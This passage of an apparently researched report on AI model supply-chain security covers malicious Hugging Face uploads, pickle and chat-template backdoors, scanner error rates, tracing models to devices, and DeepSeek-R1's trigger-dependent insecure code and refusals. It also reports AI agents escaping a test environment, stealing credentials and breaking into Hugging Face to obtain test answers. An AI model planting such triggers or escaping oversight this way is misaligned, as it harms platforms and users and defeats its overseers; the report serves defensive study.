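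Other attackers use Hugging Face without publishing a malicious model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led Roblox players to password-stealing software elsewhere. The attackers also created 201 model repositories, but these contained fake pages or nothing. In another campaign, found by the security company Bitdefender, a fake Android security app fetched malware from a Hugging Face dataset repository. The campaign appears to have had thousands of victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*. That is far more than the known victims of all the malicious models above, but these people had installed a phone app, and the attacker used Hugging Face only to store the malware.

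The download counts in the table are a poor guide to harm. An attacker can inflate them, and one server that fetches a model every time it restarts can add hundreds. Even a real download usually does nothing until the user loads the file, permits its code or runs a command. The campaign with the strongest evidence of infected machines had about an eighth as many downloads as the fake Privacy Filter.

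### Whether anyone has planted a trigger in public weights

There is no confirmed case of an attacker planting a trigger in the weights of a public model and using it against real users. The TrojAI programme's final report reached the same conclusion in 2026, and none of the later finds contradicts it.

Among the known attacks, the three models that responded to "What is" come closest to backdoored models, because they would have seemed the same to a user. But the trigger was in the template, where anyone could read and remove it.

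Attackers may not have needed anything more sophisticated. A cryptocurrency miner makes money on any server that runs it, whatever its owner uses the model for. A backdoor in the weights is useful only if its trigger appears in the model's input and someone acts on the output, which limits its value against an ordinary chatbot. Agents that run commands are a more attractive target because an attacker could choose a trigger that arises naturally in the agents' work, such as the server error in Microsoft's experiment.

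It is also much harder to find a backdoor in the weights. Investigators could read the code in every case above, and in some they could trace it to a server or a wallet. To confirm a weight backdoor, they would have to find the trigger, show that somebody planted it and show that somebody used it. Düzgün's scan covered every public repository but could not have detected a weight backdoor. Such backdoors are probably rare in public models, given how well simpler attacks work, but the lack of reported cases is weaker evidence of this than it would be for malicious files.

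An attacker could also tamper with a model that people already trust. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then collected credentials and reached several internal clusters. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models but was still investigating. A user who had kept a trusted copy or hash of a model from before the break-in could check independently whether the public version had changed.

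### The borderline case of DeepSeek-R1

The weights of DeepSeek-R1, a public model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, seem to contain behaviour that depends on particular words. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether politically sensitive words led the model to write less secure code. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

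The researchers gave each model 50 programming tasks and varied the instruction that came before them, adding irrelevant details, for example that the model was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With 121 wordings of the instruction and five attempts at each combination of task and wording, they collected 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded how secure the code was. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

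R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the instruction. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but based on the published figures it is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned by the Chinese government.

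R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which may then have affected the code it writes. Researchers call such side effects *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

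The effect is open to doubt. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspected cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gave the rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. The experiment was also small. Each wording produced only 250 answers, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable ones, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. Among 120 altered wordings, chance could easily produce a few differences that large. CrowdStrike's broader claim about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong would be more convincing if it combined results from many wordings, but the article does not give those rates.

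*gersonkroiz's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several failed attempts to repeat the result. According to the post, the original article left out many details of the design, and the people trying to repeat the result had no security background. The failures therefore weaken the finding but don't refute it.

Even if the effect is real, it looks more like a natural trojan than a planted backdoor. Nearly three-quarters of the answers in the Tibet scenario had no severe vulnerabilities, whereas the fine-tuned models in AISLE's experiment inserted their extra line every time. An attacker who planted a trigger would probably have wanted it to work more reliably. The refusals are a stronger effect and may well result from deliberate training, but they are not hidden, because the user sees them immediately.

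Whatever the cause, CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where people will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. For example, a charity that works in Tibet could give the model the same tasks with and without the charity's name and location, then compare the code.

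## Tracing a model through copies, applications and devices

When somebody finds a harmful model, anyone who approved it has to trace it upstream to its source, to find out whether the fault began there and which related models may share it. They also have to search downstream for everything built from the model, including altered copies, programs and devices, but no single record covers the whole route.

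| Link | Record to look for | Where the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Source model to fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy | The `base_model` tag on the copy's Hugging Face page | The publisher may omit the tag or get it wrong |
| Model to program | The model's name in the source code | Code can assemble the name while running, or load a renamed local copy |
| Program to package or container image | The package's link to its source code | The package may not list the models it uses |
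| Package to running application | Public code, or the operator's own records | Outsiders cannot see private applications |
| Application to phone | The model file inside the app | The developer may have converted or renamed the file |
| Update service to device | The version shown on the device | An update can replace the model without notice |

A container image, in the third row, is a program bundled with the other software it needs, ready to run on a server.

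### Upstream to the source

To trace a copy on Hugging Face, a checker reads the `base_model` tag, which names the copy's parent, then opens the parent's page and repeats this until a model has no parent. A fine-tuned or compressed copy usually has one parent. A merge combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, so the checker has to follow every parent.

A hash identifies only exact copies. If the vendor of the invented parcel app had compressed the model to fit on handheld scanners, the file on the scanners would no longer match the download, and the vendor's build records might be the only link between them. Comparing weights, as Microsoft recommends, can help test whether a model comes from its declared base.

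What a fine-tuned copy inherits depends on where the harmful component is. A backdoor in the weights can survive fine-tuning. Harmful code in a pickle file normally does not carry over, because saving the fine-tuned model writes a new file, but the code would already have run on the computer of whoever loaded the parent model. Harmful Python files in the repository carry over only if the new publisher copies them.

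### How far flagged models have spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) carried out the downstream search for all 16,977 models flagged as of January 2026 in Insights DB, a database of scan results from the security company Protect AI. They searched GitHub, the largest public host of source code, for each model's exact name. They also used the `base_model` tags to find related models, and looked for the names in the code of Hugging Face Spaces, web applications hosted on the platform.

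| Where the models turned up | All flagged models | One sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories | 594 references in 449 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from 111 repositories | Container images from five repositories |
| Fine-tuned copies | 419 | 24 |
| Applications on Spaces | 1,239 | 82 |

Most flagged models had spread very little. Only 3,757, or 22.1%, appeared in any GitHub repository, and only 136 had a fine-tuned copy. Four models accounted for 206 of the 419 copies. The copies had 22,963 downloads, more than half of which were of copies of the sentiment classifier.

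The upstream search worked less well. Only 3,765 of the flagged models (22%) declared a parent, and 57 of these had a parent that was also flagged. The flagged models that declared no parent may not have had one, or their publishers may have left out the tag that names it.

The GitHub totals could be too low or too high. They leave out private code, models on other platforms and model names that a program assembles while running, and Nguyen and colleagues consider them a probable lower bound on exposure. But they may also count programs that mention a model without loading it. The most referenced model, with 976 references in 350 repositories, was one of Hugging Face's own test models, which developers use mainly in automated software tests. When the researchers kept only non-test Python files, 1,156 files in 817 repositories remained, about a sixth of the original repositories.

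### What a flag means

A flag is an automatic label from a scanner. Insights DB has three threat categories. *Deserialization* threats are code that runs when a user loads the file, as in a malicious pickle file. *Runtime* threats are unsafe operations that run when the model is used. *Backdoor* threats are hidden changes to the architecture that alter the output when a trigger is present.

A flag alone is weak evidence of an attack. It does not show that anyone planted the code deliberately or that the code has harmed a user, and the flagged models include Hugging Face's test model and YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model from Ultralytics. At one point the study describes flagged models as confirmed malicious, which an automatic label cannot justify. Its limitations section acknowledges that the labels may be unreliable and that the counts measure potential exposure, not confirmed exploitation.

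An unflagged model is not necessarily safe either. The scanner does not look for poisoned training data, so it could easily miss a backdoor in the weights. The study therefore provides no evidence of how common such backdoors are. It does give a rough idea of how far one could spread in a popular model, because developers copy and load models the same way whether the fault is in the file or the weights.

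### One sentiment classifier, link by link

Apart from test models, the flagged model with the most references was a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The user lxyuan published it, and it has more than 655,000 downloads. The scanner flagged it because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code.

Its full name, `distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student`, gives some clues about its origin. DistilBERT is a small language model, and a "student" is a model trained on the answers of another model, its teacher. The name does not identify the teacher, which a checker would need to know because bad behaviour can pass between models through training examples, as it did in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues.

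The 449 downstream repositories include Spark NLP, a well-established language-processing library, and Activepieces, a tool for automating office work. Activepieces names the classifier in its Hugging Face plug-in and publishes container images built from the same source code. Nguyen and colleagues say that five repositories ship images containing the model. But they looked for packages from repositories that mention a flagged model, which does not establish that the weights are inside the image. A program can instead download a model on first use, or send the text to a model on another server. To find out, an operator would have to inspect the image and record what it downloads.

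The classifier also appears in 82 Spaces, some of which load it directly. Any harmful code in the classifier's file could run on Hugging Face's servers and affect a public application. The researchers call this route plausible but do not report that it has happened.

Of the 24 fine-tuned copies, only four switched to safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code. The others kept the parent's `.bin` format, which uses pickle. Most had not been scanned, though several had triggered warnings about their pickle contents. The researchers suggest that the parent's vulnerability may have spread to them. Each copy is a new file, so a shared format is only weak evidence of that, and a checker would have to examine each copy separately.

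### Missing checks in the code

Nguyen and colleagues also studied how programs use the flagged models. They replaced every flagged name in the 1,156 Python files with the same placeholder and converted the code into graphs showing where the name went. An algorithm found 809 recurring patterns in the graphs, and removing those contained in larger patterns left 195.

The simplest programs passed the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. Others first stored the name in a variable or sent it through a function of their own. Some loaded the model only under certain conditions, which concerned practical matters such as which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or provenance.

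Some developers may still check their models. The algorithm returned only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it would have missed a precaution that few projects take. A company might also check its models before they reach the program. The result is still good evidence that code that loads models does not normally include such checks.

The researchers then looked for cases where the program's way of loading a model matched the danger the model was flagged for, and found 553. In 272, the program used a loading function that the study classed as having no safeguard against harmful pickle files. In another 261, the program left out an available safeguard or switched it off. The remaining 20 involved runtime threats.

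The 261 cases probably overstate the current danger. PyTorch 2.6 and later apply their main safeguard by default, so a program that leaves out the setting may still be protected if it runs on a recent version. Programs that switch protection off are more worrying, and in 48 cases the code explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to true.

Tools such as `pip-audit` and Dependabot warn developers when a project uses a version of a software package with a known flaw. According to the study, models have no mature equivalent. The scanner's warning appears only on the model's page, which developers may never revisit if their program downloads the model by name.

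An *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models and data in a product, would help, but the researchers consider such lists immature. A vendor can keep a simple version for each model. This list needs to record the repository's name, the exact revision, the hash of every file, any conversion or compression, and the product releases that contain the resulting model. The vendor of the parcel app could then find the affected scanners without recognising the model from its weights.

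### Models inside mobile apps

A model on a phone is harder to trace because developers usually change its format first. For LiteRT, Google's successor to TensorFlow Lite for running models on devices, a developer converts the model to the `.tflite` format and can then quantize it. Each step changes the file, and the app doesn't have to keep the model's original name.

Google's *Build once, run everywhere* reports that LiteRT, the software that runs the models, reaches more than 250,000 applications and billions of users. Those figures don't measure the reach of any one model. A backdoored model in one app would affect that app's users, while a flaw in LiteRT could affect many apps at once.

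An attacker can tamper with a model after it has reached an app. DeepPayload, a technique that Li and colleagues published in 2021, injected backdoors into models already deployed on mobile devices by changing their architecture. Checking the original model upstream would not reveal the backdoor, so the checker would have to compare the model in the installed app with the one the developer had approved.

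The route from a public repository to a phone has since become shorter. Google offers more than 100 models for its Pixel phones on Hugging Face, and developers can deliver the compiled files with their apps through a system called AI Packs. Developers can also bring their own fine-tuned small language models to Android, according to *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* (Shi, 2026).

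### Models delivered by automatic update

Some models reach devices without any app developer choosing the model file. Google's Chrome browser and Android operating system both supply a language model, Gemini Nano, which websites and apps can use. On Android, a system service called AICore runs and updates the model, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*.

Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome downloads and updates its built-in model. The first time a website or feature needs the model, Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and chooses a larger or smaller version. Two people with the same version of Chrome can therefore have different models. Chrome checks for a new model each time it starts, and it checks daily for changes to the small sets of extra weights that adapt the model to particular tasks. It downloads each new model in full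 while the old one keeps working, then switches to the new one, starting with the next request from a website.

A website cannot check which version of the model it is using. In a Google discussion group, Steiner, a Google engineer, told a developer that users won't know when an update has happened and that Google deliberately hides the version from websites (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). A developer who has tested a website with one version therefore cannot ensure that visitors use the same one.

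The record does exist on each computer. Anyone can open `chrome://on-device-internals` in Chrome to see the installed version. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* found the weights in a file called `weights.bin`, in a folder named `OptGuideOnDeviceModel`. If an organisation disables the feature by policy, Chrome deletes the model.

Gemini Nano is available on more than 140 million devices as part of Android, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* puts the reach of the software that runs language models on those three products at "hundreds of millions of devices". Neither figure shows how many devices have downloaded a particular version.

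That Privacy Guy estimates the environmental impact of a download with Chrome's two billion users in mind, but many of their devices will not have the model. Google's requirements (2024) include 22 gigabytes of free disk space and either a graphics processor with more than 4 gigabytes of memory or at least 16 gigabytes of RAM and four processor cores.

None of this suggests that Gemini Nano contains a backdoor. Google controls the whole route, which removes unknown third parties and should make it easier to replace a bad version quickly. It also means that one mistaken approval at Google could put a bad version on more devices than any repository in the Nguyen study could.

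Google said in May that the next version, Gemini Nano 4, would arrive on flagship phones later in 2026. Its origin is unusually clear. It is based on Gemma 4, whose weights are public. Outsiders can examine Gemma 4 for faults that the two models might share, but finding none would not rule out faults introduced by Google's later changes.

### The repository as a shared dependency

Users of a public repository also depend on its security. An intruder who could replace files on Hugging Face might put a harmful model under a trusted name, and every program that fetched the latest version would receive it.

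The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made this a serious concern. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents when they escaped their test environment and broke in, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved.

The agents got in through two flaws, one of which exposed secret access keys on Hugging Face's servers. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), they then used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several internal clusters. They also used a compromised GitHub application to gain permission to change source code, and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to probe the system that builds the company's software.

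Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the intrusion ended, reported no sign that the agents had altered a hosted model. By 27 July the company had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. In a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the test and its solutions. It also said that the attack had affected no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

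The evidence against tampering is strongest for Hugging Face's own software. The company's review found no unauthorised changes to its code, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. These accounts do not describe an equivalent comparison for the millions of hosted models. The agents probably did not tamper with the models, since they apparently wanted the answers and tampering would not have helped them get those. However, noze points out that the detailed account comes from the victim and that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it at the time.

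Most programs also use the same few pieces of software to load models. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects using Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other frameworks often relied on the same Hugging Face download functions. A warning built into those functions could therefore reach developers across many frameworks, but a flaw in shared loading code can spread just as widely.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, has about seven million downloads a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes several flaws, fixed in version 0.38.0 in May 2026, that could let a crafted repository run code without the user's permission. In one case, the library checked the configuration in one request and loaded the model in a second. If the publisher changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between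 them, the library would run unchecked code.

The attack worked only on a first download, and any single attempt would probably fail. But the publisher of a popular model could briefly switch to the harmful configuration, reach some of the people downloading at that moment, and switch back. An investigator who later looked only at the latest files would find a harmless configuration. To see what had run, they would need the repository's history or the victim's saved copy.

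## Checking a model's files before loading them

In the main attacks found so far in public model repositories, the harmful part was code or an instruction in the files, which a reviewer can look for without loading the model. Loading a file can run code hidden in it, so a careful reviewer first lists the files, pins the version, refuses formats that can run code, reads the configuration, any custom code and the chat template, and looks for data the format does not account for. The reviewer then loads the model on an isolated machine.

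### List every file and fix the version

The list should give the size and hash of each file, including files in subfolders and archives. A file's size alone can expose a fake. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a repository that posed as a version of Qwen2 in March 2026. Its weight file took up 10.2 kilobytes, when the weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes. A reviewer can estimate the right size by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of bytes each one takes. For example, seven billion parameters at two bytes each need about 14 gigabytes.

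The list also shows scripts and Python files the model should not need. A harmful file with an ordinary name and a plausible size would not stand out.

The reviewer should then download one exact version, identified by its commit hash (the fingerprint of a repository at one moment), and use that copy for both the check and the product. A branch name such as `main` is not enough, because the branch's contents change whenever the publisher uploads something. As with the two GGUF models altered in November, fixing the version keeps out later changes but not anything harmful already there.

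Code that comes with a model can also download other files while it runs. For *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) used Bandit, which looks for risky patterns in Python code, to check models from five platforms. On Hugging Face models, Bandit gave 3,803 warnings about unsafe downloads, which it issues when code fetches something from the Hub without specifying a fixed version. So a reviewer who has fixed the model's version may still need to fix the versions of other files the code downloads.

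### Refuse formats that can run code

Most of the instructions in a pickle file build ordinary values, such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name from any Python module on the computer and call it with values from the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets pickle rebuild almost any Python object, including models that need a special function to restore their weights. But Python does not distinguish such a function from one that runs a system command.

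Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face created to replace pickle for weights, has no instructions for importing or calling functions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, a file contains a text header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the blocks of numbers, and then the numbers themselves. The loader only has to copy them into memory. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security review found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though it found some imprecision in the format's specification.

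Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that a tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could itself run harmful code. Anyone converting an untrusted pickle file should therefore use an isolated machine.

A safe file format does not guarantee that the model behaves safely. Safetensors preserves the weights exactly, including any backdoor in them, so the hypothetical parcel model would still label a damaged box "intact" when the green dot was in view.

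| Format | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|
| Pickle and joblib, often in `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.bin` or `.joblib` files | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes, by design |
| Keras's `.keras` in safe mode, and Skops | Not by design, but flaws have allowed it |
| ONNX | Unlikely, because it permits only a limited set of operations |
| XGBoost's JSON format | It stores no executable code |
| GGUF | The weights contain no code, but the chat template is a script |
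| Safetensors | No |

Most of these classifications come from *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, which examined five popular frameworks. The paper also tested Keras and Skops, which are advertised as loading complete models safely, and found three previously unknown flaws in each that could let an attacker run code. The developers have since patched them. Both frameworks describe models in JSON, a plain text format, but their loading software performed actions based on some of that text.

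Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered Keras's safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, although the Keras developers later fixed the latest flaw. Many users may not know about the team's assessment. In the researchers' survey, words such as "safe" in settings and documentation strongly influenced how secure people thought a framework was.

Refusing pickle files is easier than it used to be. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but they included older repositories, so the two figures do not measure how fast pickle is disappearing. Many repositories offer both pickle and safetensors files, and in those cases a reviewer can download only the safetensors file.

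A pickle file is not a sign of bad intent, since its publisher may be a well-known organisation such as OpenAI, NVIDIA or IBM. The reviewer should check a file's contents as well as its name, because several formats use the ending `.bin`.

### Scanning the pickle files that remain

If a product needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, the reviewer can use a scanner or a restricted loader. A scanner examines the file without loading it, and most scanners look for calls to a list of functions known to be dangerous. A restricted loader stops the file from calling any function that is not on an approved list.

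A list of dangerous functions misses any harmful function not on the list. A list of approved functions blocks new attacks, but it also blocks harmless models that need an unusual function. For example, attackers can use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object, but Qin and colleagues found that the file for the image-recognition model YOLO11 also uses it to rebuild the model. Three scanners reported YOLO11 as unsafe.

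Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious and 252 harmless model files to compare the two approaches. Ali and Case later tested more tools on the same files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files blocked or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for known dangers | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Combines both lists | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Looks for known dangers | 2 | 91 |
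| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits approved functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits functions that the model's own library needs | 0 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 37 | 0 |

One of the 84 "malicious" files turned out to be harmless, so every count of misses above zero is one too high.

The restricted loaders stopped every attack, but PyTorch's also blocked 38% of the harmless files. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library Flair, switch off the restricted loader to keep such models working. A developer who calls Flair's loading function may not realise that the protection is off.

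Qin and colleagues ran a larger test with 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could scan, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan had a false positive rate of only 4.9%, but it missed seven malicious files and failed to scan 218 files across both groups. A file that a scanner cannot read should not count as safe.

The two tests gave different results for some tools. PickleScan's false positive rate was 6% on the first set of files and 29% on the second. Fickling, a scanner that uses a list of approved functions, missed 82 of 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's test but only 1.2% of those it scanned in Qin and colleagues' test. The two sets of files overlapped only partly, and the scanners' versions or settings may also have differed. A scanner's published error rate is therefore a weak guide to how it will perform on other models.

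Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether each suspicious function's use looks legitimate. It found all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged seven harmless ones on average. This result is promising but depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DITTO missed 24 malicious files.

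Hugging Face shows the results of several scanners on its file pages, and VirusTotal (2025) says its own results were added in October 2025. A warning label does not prove that a file is malicious. Of the 8,859 recent pickle files with a valid result in Qin and colleagues' survey, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the researchers classed all 21 of the "unsafe" files as harmless.

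Scanners also have flaws. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* describes three that could have let harmful models pass. PickleScan's developer has since fixed them, but an old "safe" result may come from a version with a known flaw, so the reviewer should repeat the scan with the current version.

For a pickle file that nobody can replace, a restricted loader is a better main defence than a scanner, because it refuses to load unfamiliar functions, which a scanner can miss. If the loader rejects the file, someone should find out what the rejected function does before approving it. Switching the restriction off would also remove the protection against everything else in the file.

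### Read the configuration and custom code

A configuration file should describe the model's architecture. The reviewer should look for fields that point to Python files or to another repository, because the loading software may fetch and run the code there.

Checking a model's files is necessary even when `trust_remote_code` is off. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that a flaw in Transformers let a configuration file run outside code, but only on computers with the optional `kernels` package. That package is common on machines that run models on graphics processors, and users had downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times before the fix.

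The Hacker News reports that the maintainers of Diffusers advised users who could not immediately install the May 2026 fixes to check downloaded models for unexpected Python files before loading them. The check is sensible for any model, but updating the library is more reliable protection.

Few models need custom code. Siddiq and colleagues found signs of it in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.7%), and in 3.2% of repositories on OpenCSG and 4.6% on ModelScope, two other large platforms. All 42 repositories on two much smaller platforms, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, relied on custom code. The figures for the large platforms may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted any repository that contained certain Python files, whether or not the model needed them.

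A company could therefore refuse custom code by default and lose few models, though some would be important. The researchers give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model loaded with `trust_remote_code` on.

When a model needs custom code, someone has to read it. Siddiq and colleagues traced which Python files could run when a model loads and found 67,009 out of 128,487. A reviewer can start with such files but should not ignore the rest, because Python code can choose what to import while it runs.

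Automatic code checkers are a poor substitute for reading the code. Bandit found at least one problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned `assert` statements, a common and mostly harmless way to test assumptions. YARA, which looks for known malware patterns, mostly flagged a 3D graphics file format. A person reading the code should look for commands sent to the operating system, network connections, attempts to read passwords, and text that the program decodes and then runs, though even a careful reader can miss well-disguised malicious code.

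The `trust_remote_code` setting lets the publisher's code do anything the user's own programs can do, but some developers don't realize this. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions and found people who thought the setting only allowed the software to read a model's metadata, and others who confused it with locking the version. None of the five platforms fully isolated such code, and only Hugging Face had comprehensive automatic scanning when the researchers checked in October 2025.

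### Read the chat template

A chat template can give the model instructions that the user never sees. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, researchers altered the templates of 18 language models so that an ordinary phrase, "please answer precisely", triggered wrong answers. The models' average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present, but the researchers measured no meaningful loss without it.

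They also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners flagged none of them. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, but the altered templates used only normal features of the template language. The alteration added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

The best check is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository, which shows every addition. The reviewer should also confirm which template the product will use, since a repository can contain more than one and an app can supply its own.

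Companies often change templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, so rejecting every template that differs from the original would cause many false positives. The researchers suggest looking for a template that checks whether the user's message contains particular words and then adds an instruction for the model. Templates rarely have a good reason to do this. But an attacker could disguise this behavior, so a reviewer should not approve a template they do not understand.

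Platforms could do much of this checking for everyone. In April 2026, the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face shared only 3,130 distinct chat templates. One person spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 13 working weeks, and would then only have to read new ones.

The researchers reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers. Hugging Face decided that the problem was not a vulnerability in its platform and planned no immediate changes, but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

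Hugging Face is partly right, since a template that adds instructions is working as designed. But few users are likely to read a script inside a file of several gigabytes, and the malicious templates found in November 2026 show that attackers know this. A warning when a copy's template differs from the original's would help users without restricting what templates can do.

### Look for data the format does not account for

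The header of a safetensors or GGUF file shows where each block of weights belongs, so a reviewer can calculate where the file should end. For safetensors, the calculation is

expected size = 8 + H + D,

where H is the length of the header in bytes, D is the length of the weight data, and the first 8 bytes store H. A file with a header of 20,000 bytes and 300,000,000 bytes of weights should take up exactly 300,020,008 bytes. If it is larger, something else is in it.

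This check would have exposed the trojans attached to two GGUF models in November. GGUF allows a little padding between blocks, so the calculation is slightly different, but the padding is too small to hold a whole program.

The reviewer should also check whether a file is valid in more than one format, because a scanner might read such a file as harmless weights while another program reads it as something else. Trail of Bits considered such files in its review of safetensors.

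Neither check finds data hidden inside the weights, because the file still has the right size and format. Separate code is needed to extract and run such data, so the earlier search for scripts and custom code is more likely to catch this kind of attack.

### Load the model on an isolated machine

The last step is to load the approved copy on a machine that holds no passwords or access keys and cannot reach the company's network. The reviewer records which programs start, which files they open and which connections they attempt, then wipes the machine. This may expose harmful code that the earlier steps missed, whatever its format or disguise.

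Ali and Case's ModelShield automates this. It records the requests a model makes to the operating system and separates them from the loading software's normal activity. Half of its scans took no more than 12.3 seconds.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files, but it missed 37 of the 84 labelled malicious. Of these misses, 28 are less serious. In 23 cases the code ran but did nothing harmful, usually just printing a message. Four files were broken or incomplete, and one was the mislabelled file. The other nine misses are more worrying. Five files needed software that the test machine lacked, and four targeted Windows, while the test machine ran Linux. The test machine should therefore have the same operating system and software as the machines that will run the product.

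The researchers also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in the spring of 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, and described two as real-world malware. In 19 of the 41, the harmful code acted only when the model ran, not when it loaded, so a reviewer should also run the model on some inputs.

ModelScan found only 12 of these 41 models and PickleScan found 23, but the comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 were the ones it had detected. A fairer test used 10,000 of the models. Several conventional scanners together flagged 565 of them, but a manual review confirmed only eight as malicious, and the other 557 were false alarms. ModelShield had found five of the eight. It missed two because they crashed the loading software before their code ran, and the third because that model only read a sensitive file and did nothing further with it.

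Code that waits for a certain date, input or type of computer can stay inactive throughout the test. A backdoor in the weights can go unnoticed even when its trigger appears, because the model only calculates a different answer. The parcel model would look the same to the monitoring software whether or not it labelled a damaged box correctly.

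## Searching a classifier's weights for a hidden trigger

Checking a model's files and watching it run will not reveal a backdoor in its weights. For a *classifier*, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, a checker can use trigger inversion to search for the trigger, or weight analysis to look for traces of the backdoor in the weights. In their usual form, both methods need access to the weights, so they don't work on a model offered only as an online service.

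| | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Example inputs needed | A set of clean examples | None |
| Reference models needed | None for the basic method, though some later versions learn from them | Clean and backdoored models of the same architecture, often dozens or hundreds |
| Computing | Minutes to days for each model | A lot to prepare the reference models, then little for each new model |
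| Result | A possible trigger, which the checker can test | A score |
| Best suited to | Larger models, and models with no close relatives | Smaller models, and big batches of similar ones |

A vendor that has downloaded a single unusual model should normally start with inversion, because building a reference set for one decision is rarely worth the effort. A platform that receives thousands of fine-tuned copies of the same few models can make better use of weight analysis. It could then run inversion on the suspicious copies, a combination that Reese and colleagues suggest for future work.

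### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

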